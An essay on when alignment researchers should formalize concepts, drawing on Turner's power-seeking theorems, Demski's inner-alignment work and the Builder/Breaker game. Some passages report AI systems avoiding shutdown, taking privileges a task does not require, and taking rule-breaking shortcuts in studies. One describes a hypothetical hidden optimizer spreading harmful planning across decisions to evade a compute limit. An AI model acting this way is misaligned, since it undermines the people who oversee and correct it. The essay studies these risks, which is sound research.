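POWER(s, γ) = ((1 - γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ) - R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, V(s, γ) is the most reward an agent can collect from state s onwards, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each step's reward counts relative to the previous step's. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control where it already is, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

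Turner's informal account, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, has an agent choose between candy, chocolate and hugging a friend, and stay with its choice forever. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of the three averages 3/4, so the starting state has a POWER of 3/4. With only one option, it would be 1/2. In a second version, the agent must first choose between taking the candy and waiting, and only waiting leads to the chocolate and the hug. For two-thirds of reward functions, an agent that cares enough about the future should wait, because two of the three final outcomes require waiting.

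The general proofs work by swapping rewards between states. If a reward function makes candy best, swapping the rewards of candy and chocolate gives one that makes chocolate best. Candy therefore can't be best for more reward functions than chocolate, and the functions that make hugging best are in addition to those that favour chocolate. The same argument applies with shutdown in place of candy. If shutdown is one of a thousand final states that are equally likely to be best, it is best for only 0.1% of reward functions, and a far-sighted optimal agent will avoid it for the rest.

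Turner and colleagues wrote that their results covered only optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes, but they expected the main conclusions to generalize. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected on LessWrong that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, more like a cheat sheet than a skill, and that theorizing about it would make trained systems harder to understand. Turner replied that researchers should solve a simplified problem first and add realism later. Shimi sided with Ngo, pointing out that even AlphaGo doesn't play optimally. If a danger arises only at optimality, he wrote, studying it is probably a waste of time, and if it arises earlier, researchers who watch for optimality will notice it too late.

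Turner later accepted this view. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power*. They showed that a tendency to seek power follows from a much weaker property shared by many ways of making decisions, which is roughly that changing a system's target can redirect its choices. On 16 May 2023, Turner added a note to the earlier informal account, calling it beautiful, technically correct and "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner wrote that the post gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward does. Reward is a signal that adjusts a system during training, and the trained system need not pursue it. Turner also returned to the thread with Ngo to say that not listening had been "a serious error" that made the work much less impactful.

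That is direct testimony that a formal choice held a researcher back. The paper that dropped optimality came about three years after the first version of the theorems. It's hard to know how much of that time was delay, because the later paper isolates the mechanism behind the earlier proofs, and Turner might not have found that mechanism without them.

Other people kept citing the theorems after Turner stopped believing they mattered for alignment. Before the theorems were published, a reader on LessWrong had warned against presenting them as formal proof of a core argument about AI risk. Three years after Turner's note, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, still cite the 2021 paper for the idea that capable goal-directed systems will naturally seek power. They measure power-seeking without the formula for POWER, by giving models system administration tasks and looking for behaviour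 such as taking privileges a task doesn't require. They report rates of 0 to about 5% for each of seven frontier models. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) found rule-breaking shortcuts of this general kind in 5.1% of 1,680 runs with ten models, and more often when the honest route was blocked. The definition of POWER didn't determine what either study measured, and neither result tests the theorems, which concern optimal policies.

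### What such cases can prove

These cases show that careful researchers adopt definitions that don't fit, and that some of them regret it. The cases aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Shimi and Turner reported their own mistakes, and Demski wrote up the view he wanted to refute.

The known cases of premature formalization could mislead in either direction. People call a formalization premature only after it disappoints them, so the known cases leave out early definitions that turned out well, which makes early formalization look worse than it is. But people can write only about mistakes they have recognized, so the known cases also leave out any poor definition that everyone still accepts, which would be the most serious kind.

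There is no record of what would have happened if these researchers had waited to formalize. Turner might have reached the 2022 result sooner, or not at all. A reader once asked Shimi for a retrospective on the goal-directedness work, covering what he did right and wrong and what advice his earlier self needed. Shimi answered that he could probably write one after a bit of rereading. Such an account would be useful, but he would be writing it knowing the outcome.

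A better record would start before anyone knew the outcome. Someone could list every formal definition that appeared on the Alignment Forum in a given year, ask each author how well their definition fits the concept, and check several years later which definitions people still used. To learn whether waiting helps, they would also have to follow researchers who worked on the same concepts but put off formalizing them.

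## The case for formalizing early, and how to judge the moment

Waiting to formalize can also be a mistake, because an idea may seem clear until someone tries to write it down exactly. MIRI's older work relied on this. In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Soares proposed asking whether you could write a program that solves the problem on a computer with unlimited power. If you couldn't, faster computers won't help, and you are probably missing an idea.

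### Chess and diamonds

Soares's historical example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, was a hoax with a person inside. He was right, but part of his argument was that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, whereas a chess player has a choice of moves. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how to program a computer to play perfectly.

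The program follows every possible line of play to its end and then works backwards. Suppose White has two possible moves. After one, Black can choose between a winning reply and a losing one. After the other, every reply leads to a draw. Black would choose the winning reply, so White should play for the draw. This answers Poe because, although White has a choice of moves, each step in calculating which one to play follows necessarily from the step before.

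No computer could finish this calculation for a whole game of chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion nearly half a century later, searched only part of the tree of moves and used rules of thumb for the rest. But Soares thought that someone who knew only what Poe knew wouldn't have been ready to write a practical program.

For alignment, Soares asked how to make a hypothetical computer the size of Jupiter produce as much diamond as possible. A chemist would accept a definition of diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. If an indestructible box gave out a score for diamond, brute force would work. The program could try every prediction rule up to some length, keep the ones that fit its observations, and take the actions they predict will score highest. Without the box, the program has to identify diamond within its own model of the world. Nobody knew how to write that part,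 or how to keep it working after the program discovers that atoms consist of smaller particles. Trying to program the goal showed where the chemist's definition was incomplete.

Soares also argued that formal theories give people ways to check their work. For example, a system that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability can never learn something it initially gave a probability of zero, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Someone who knows probability theory can look for such zeros in advance.

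One reader objected that assuming unlimited computing power might draw attention to the wrong questions, and suspected that the puzzle about atoms and smaller particles arose only because people pictured intelligence as a brute-force search. If so, the test itself has a hidden formal assumption.

The chess example is also easier than alignment in one respect. Chess had exact rules long before Poe, so nobody had to ask whether Shannon's program used the right definition of checkmate. The test can show that a definition is incomplete, but not that a complete definition describes the wrong thing. Squared correlation, for example, passes easily because it takes only a few lines of code.

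### Misconceptions from informal work

In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Demski made a more specific complaint about informal work. Training searches a huge space of possible models for one that scores well. The inner alignment problem is that the model it finds may itself pursue a goal, possibly one its designers didn't intend. Researchers call such a model a mesa-optimizer. The paper that introduced many people to the problem relied on informal stories, such as an analogy with evolution, and Demski kept meeting people who mistook the stories for the problem. One of them thought the danger applied to systems trained to pursue rewards but not to systems like GPT, which learn to predict.

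Another person claimed that a mesa-optimizer must be more complex than a model that only predicts, because it needs goals and a planning method as well as a picture of the world. A preference for simple models would then filter it out. Demski exposed a gap in this argument without proving a theorem, just by asking for an exact measure of complexity. Suppose we use the length of the shortest program, and predicting the data takes a million bits. If the data describe people who have goals and make plans, those million bits already include a description of planning. A mesa-optimizer could reuse that description and might need very few extra bits.

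Richard Ngo replied in the comments that the less people know about mesa-optimization, the more they should aim for qualitative understanding, because quantitative work has to build on it. He gave the example of writing a country's constitution, where formal methods wouldn't be much use. Demski agreed in principle, and admitted that trying to be more formal had so far revealed difficulties that informal work could help with. He still expected to find formal problems worth working on. His admission supports Ngo's case for informal work, but also his own case for formal work, since the formal attempts revealed the difficulties.

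Another reader who favoured formalizing had found that a formal definition seldom captures everything people expected, but that the mismatch exposes ambiguities and often leads to progress. This reader thought discussions of goal-directedness and inner alignment kept getting stuck. One person offers a definition as a first step, everyone else replies that it isn't what *they* mean, and nobody takes the second step. Shimi worries that people will keep a bad definition too long, but this reader worried that they drop definitions before learning anything from them. Demski had apologized for offering only "a cloud of possible formal versions", and the reader advised him to pick one and see what safety mechanisms it suggested.

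### How far the two sides agree

The reader who introduced the word "premature" in 2021 went further and argued that many productive lines of research *should* produce formalizations that look premature. In this reader's view, trying to formalize a concept is how researchers check whether they understand it as well as they think. The reader borrowed Yudkowsky's question of whether you understand a property well enough to write a program that has it.

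Shimi agreed with almost all of this, and accepted that anyone who had totally deconfused a concept should be able to write it down as a mathematical model, but he thought many applications don't require going that far. He may have conceded too much. In an earlier discussion of goal-directedness, someone had pointed out that people talk about tables without confusion even though there is no formal definition of a table. And even if anyone who fully understands a concept can formalize it, a formalization isn't evidence enough that anyone fully understands the concept.

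Bensinger replied to Shimi that Pearl's theory of causality was itself deconfusion. For example, a low barometer reading is evidence of a coming storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't make a storm more likely. People often confuse these two ideas, and Pearl's notation separates them. He writes the chance of a storm as P(storm | low) when someone sees a low reading, and as P(storm | do(low)) when someone forces the reading to be low. In the same comments on Shimi's post, Bensinger explained that MIRI came to its formal problems by trying to sketch how to align an AI and immediately getting stuck on self-reference and counterfactuals. He didn't expect the eventual solution to look like decision theory. He saw confusion about such basics as a sign that researchers couldn't yet search efficiently for a solution, much as someone unsure whether a machine can play chess couldn't search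 efficiently for a good chess program.

The people who warned against formalizing too early also want a lot of formal work. Wentworth wrote in 2022 that finding the right operationalization should typically be the central focus of a project. His work on abstraction began with examples and an intuitive story, in which an abstraction discards most information about a thing but keeps whatever matters far away from it. Most of the work then went into finding a definition that matched the examples and allowed proofs. Shimi thought his warning could harm people from philosophy and the social sciences other than economics, who are often already suspicious of mathematics, and he urged them to build *more* mathematical models. The right moment to formalize may therefore differ from person to person.

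### Three use-cases for "optimization"

To define a concept, Wentworth starts with one use-case, a particular problem the concept must help solve, because it is easier to see what the definition must satisfy in a concrete problem. He then checks whether those requirements still make sense in other use-cases, and only then unifies the results. He compares this to triangulating a point on a map and generally expects to need at least three use-cases. He picks ones that are as different as possible but still seem to involve the same phenomenon.

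"Optimization" is a good concept to try this on, because Wentworth and Demski argued about it at length in the comments on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. One use-case is Shannon's chess program, which has a list of moves and a way to score each. From this, we might define optimization as finding the option with the highest score.

The definition from chess doesn't cover training a neural network. Suppose a network gets 4% of the training examples and 7% of new examples wrong after ten passes through the training data, and 1% and 10% wrong after fifty. An engineer would rather stop after ten passes, even though the network then does worse on the examples it is learning from, because the engineer wants accuracy on the data the network will be used on. Nobody can calculate that accuracy beforehand, so nobody has the true scores the definition requires. Demski calls this optimization under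 uncertainty.

Demski also mentions online convex optimization, in which a procedure makes a series of decisions and learns how good each one was only afterwards, with no final answer to search for. For example, a delivery firm might decide each morning how to divide its vans between two routes, and learn about the traffic only in the evening. The firm can judge its procedure by regret, which is the total hours the vans spend on the road minus the hours they would have spent under the best fixed division in hindsight. If the vans spend 3,100 hours on the road over 100 days, and the best fixed division would have taken 3,000, the regret is 100 hours, or an average of one hour a day. With a good procedure, this average shrinks towards zero over time.

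Demski prefers to think about optimization under uncertainty in terms of regret, which suggests a definition for all three use-cases. We could call a process an optimizer if it does nearly as well, by some standard, as the best of a given set of alternatives, whether or not it can calculate the standard itself. But if the standard is being as low as possible, a stone that rolls to the bottom of a valley also counts as an optimizer. That may not matter for comparing delivery procedures, but it would be a serious fault when looking for dangerous goals inside a neural network, so finding such goals should have been one of the use-cases.

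Wentworth himself was not persuaded that Demski's examples belonged together. He said he was partly confused and partly unconvinced, and he doubted that the examples were about uncertainty in the usual sense. This is a problem for triangulation, because people who are confused about a concept will often disagree about what counts as an example of it.

The choice also affects what people work on. Wentworth thinks that once someone has correctly specified the objective, the training data and the initial assumptions, the only inner alignment problem left is that something might exploit an imperfect search. Demski thinks unwanted optimizers can also enter through the assumptions a learning algorithm uses to fill in what the data leave open, and counts this as an inner alignment problem too. They came to agree informally that one could probably separate the goal from the handling of uncertainty,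 but neither had a formalism for doing so.

### Playing Builder and Breaker

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski decides when to formalize by looking at the objections to a plan. The Builder proposes a plan for making AI safe, and the Breaker looks for a counterexample. They work together to find a plan that rests on few assumptions, all of them plausible. The game comes from a document on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, in which any counterexample counted, however improbable. Demski also allows arguments about probability. For example, a plan that needs at least one of ten coins to land heads has about a one in a thousand chance of failing, which may be too high, but with a billion coins the risk is negligible.

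Suppose the Builder wants an AI to run a city's traffic lights and to be sure that the AI isn't secretly optimizing for something else. Most of the moves below are adapted from Demski's prospectus.

The Builder first proposes choosing the smallest circuit that does the job, expecting this to favour a table of ready-made answers over a program that plans ahead. The Breaker replies that a table needs an entry for every possible input. With 100 on-off sensors, that is 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰, and a circuit that plans would be far smaller. This objection holds on any reasonable definition of "optimization", so there is no point in formalizing the term yet.

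The Builder then limits the system to a million steps of calculation per decision. The Breaker again needs no exact definition to see the problem. The lights will run for years, so if a harmful plan takes a billion steps to work out, the system could spend 1% of each decision's steps on it and finish after 100,000 decisions.

Next, the Builder forbids the system to carry any "significant planning" over from one decision to the next. The Breaker asks whether a running average of yesterday's traffic would count as significant planning. Demski considers this fiddly technical objection a good sign, because it means the Breaker finds the plan plausible and can't judge it properly without more detail, so it is time to formalize. Before that point, Demski would keep the problem informal.

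*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* offers four candidates. Two identify the optimizer itself, one by its significant inference after training and the other by its explicit representation of goals. The other two only limit the system's errors, one by counting them and the other by giving more weight to errors at important moments. The weighting matters because a system might choose when to err, and one that makes ten million decisions a year with an error rate of one in a million can still make ten errors a year.

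Demski calls a definition "tight" if ruling out everything it covers also rules out the danger, even if it covers harmless things too. A strong enough limit on errors is tight, because turning against the users would be an error. A tight definition can fit the ordinary concept poorly and still support a safety guarantee, so for this purpose the warning about premature formalization is too strict. The limits on errors don't define optimization at all, which supports Shimi's view that an application may not need a formal definition of the concept people started with.

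The timing rule isn't fully reliable. Demski notes that a Breaker may vaguely feel that the whole plan is doomed but find only technical objections. He thinks that ruling out such plans one by one is still progress, though slow. Meanwhile, the players could spend months formalizing terms for a plan that can't work.

Turner objected that the game pushes people to keep assuming speculative dangers are real, until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". Turner's example was an AI that gets rewards for approaching diamonds. It might come to value either diamonds or whatever produces the reward. A Breaker will raise the second possibility, and people may conclude that simple reinforcement learning can't work, instead of running experiments to find out what makes each outcome likely.

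Demski answered that a counterexample need not end the discussion. The Builder can argue that it is improbable, return to an abandoned plan, or test the disputed assumption by experiment. He admitted a bias against experiments because he didn't see how results from today's systems would carry over to much more capable ones. Turner agreed that his criticism applied to the game as he remembered people playing it, and not necessarily to Demski's version. Turner's worry still matters for deciding when to formalize, since players who dismiss a simple plan too early may formalize concepts that only a more complicated plan needs.

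### When proofs become cheap

AI has made formal work easier. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. AI systems also write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that such checking becomes more important as AI-written arguments get too hard for experts to review. People would then have one task left, "checking that the formal statement is the theorem we meant".

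When a concept is confused, most of the work of formalizing it is finding a definition that matches what people mean by it. For example, someone who defines "leaks no information" as zero correlation could get a machine-checked proof that a device leaks nothing even though an enemy reads every message.

Mathematicians have long known that definitions can be harder than proofs. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis describes a theorem whose proof was so straightforward that he never wrote out its hundreds of pages of detail. For him, the hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding concepts that made it easy to state.

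Fast AI-generated proofs strengthen the case for formalizing early in one way, because a researcher can write down five definitions of optimization, ask an AI what follows from each, and discard those with absurd consequences. This used to take months, which was a good reason to think carefully before starting. But someone attached to a bad definition can also produce theorems about it much faster, and a long list of machine-checked results may make the definition look better than it is. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether people ask for counterexamples as often as they ask for proofs.

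Some alignment researchers expect easily produced theory to help safety more than it helps AI capabilities. They argue that developers can improve capabilities by trial and error, but safety requires something that works every time. One researcher responded that philosophical understanding would be a central bottleneck. Another doubted that proof checkers would help much with agent foundations, because people in that field care more about mathematical understanding than about formal verification.

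It may also be hard to direct new talent to the parts of the alignment problem that matter. One commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* doubted this was feasible and referred readers to *A hermeneutic net for agency*. That post proposes examining all the concepts relevant to alignment together, because questioning any one leads to others that are just as unclear. For each concept, researchers would collect examples, intuitions, formal versions and the properties it ought to have, and study how these relate. A formal definition can then be useful early without anyone having to treat it as final.

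Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gave similar advice in November 2025 to people starting work on the hardest technical problems. He warned that anyone who talks only about "nice, empirical, mathematical things" is searching under a streetlight, where it is easiest to look. He also wrote that there is no list of the important problems, because the field has not managed to state them well. This limits what a theorem-proving AI can contribute, since someone has to state a theorem before a machine can prove it.

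He suggested playing Builder/Breaker five or ten times as much as one otherwise would. He advised beginners to play it mostly on complete proposals for safe AI, because someone who studies a single component may not notice that the difficulty has only moved to another part of the plan. He said he was giving this advice without evidence or caveats, after about ten years of work on the problem.
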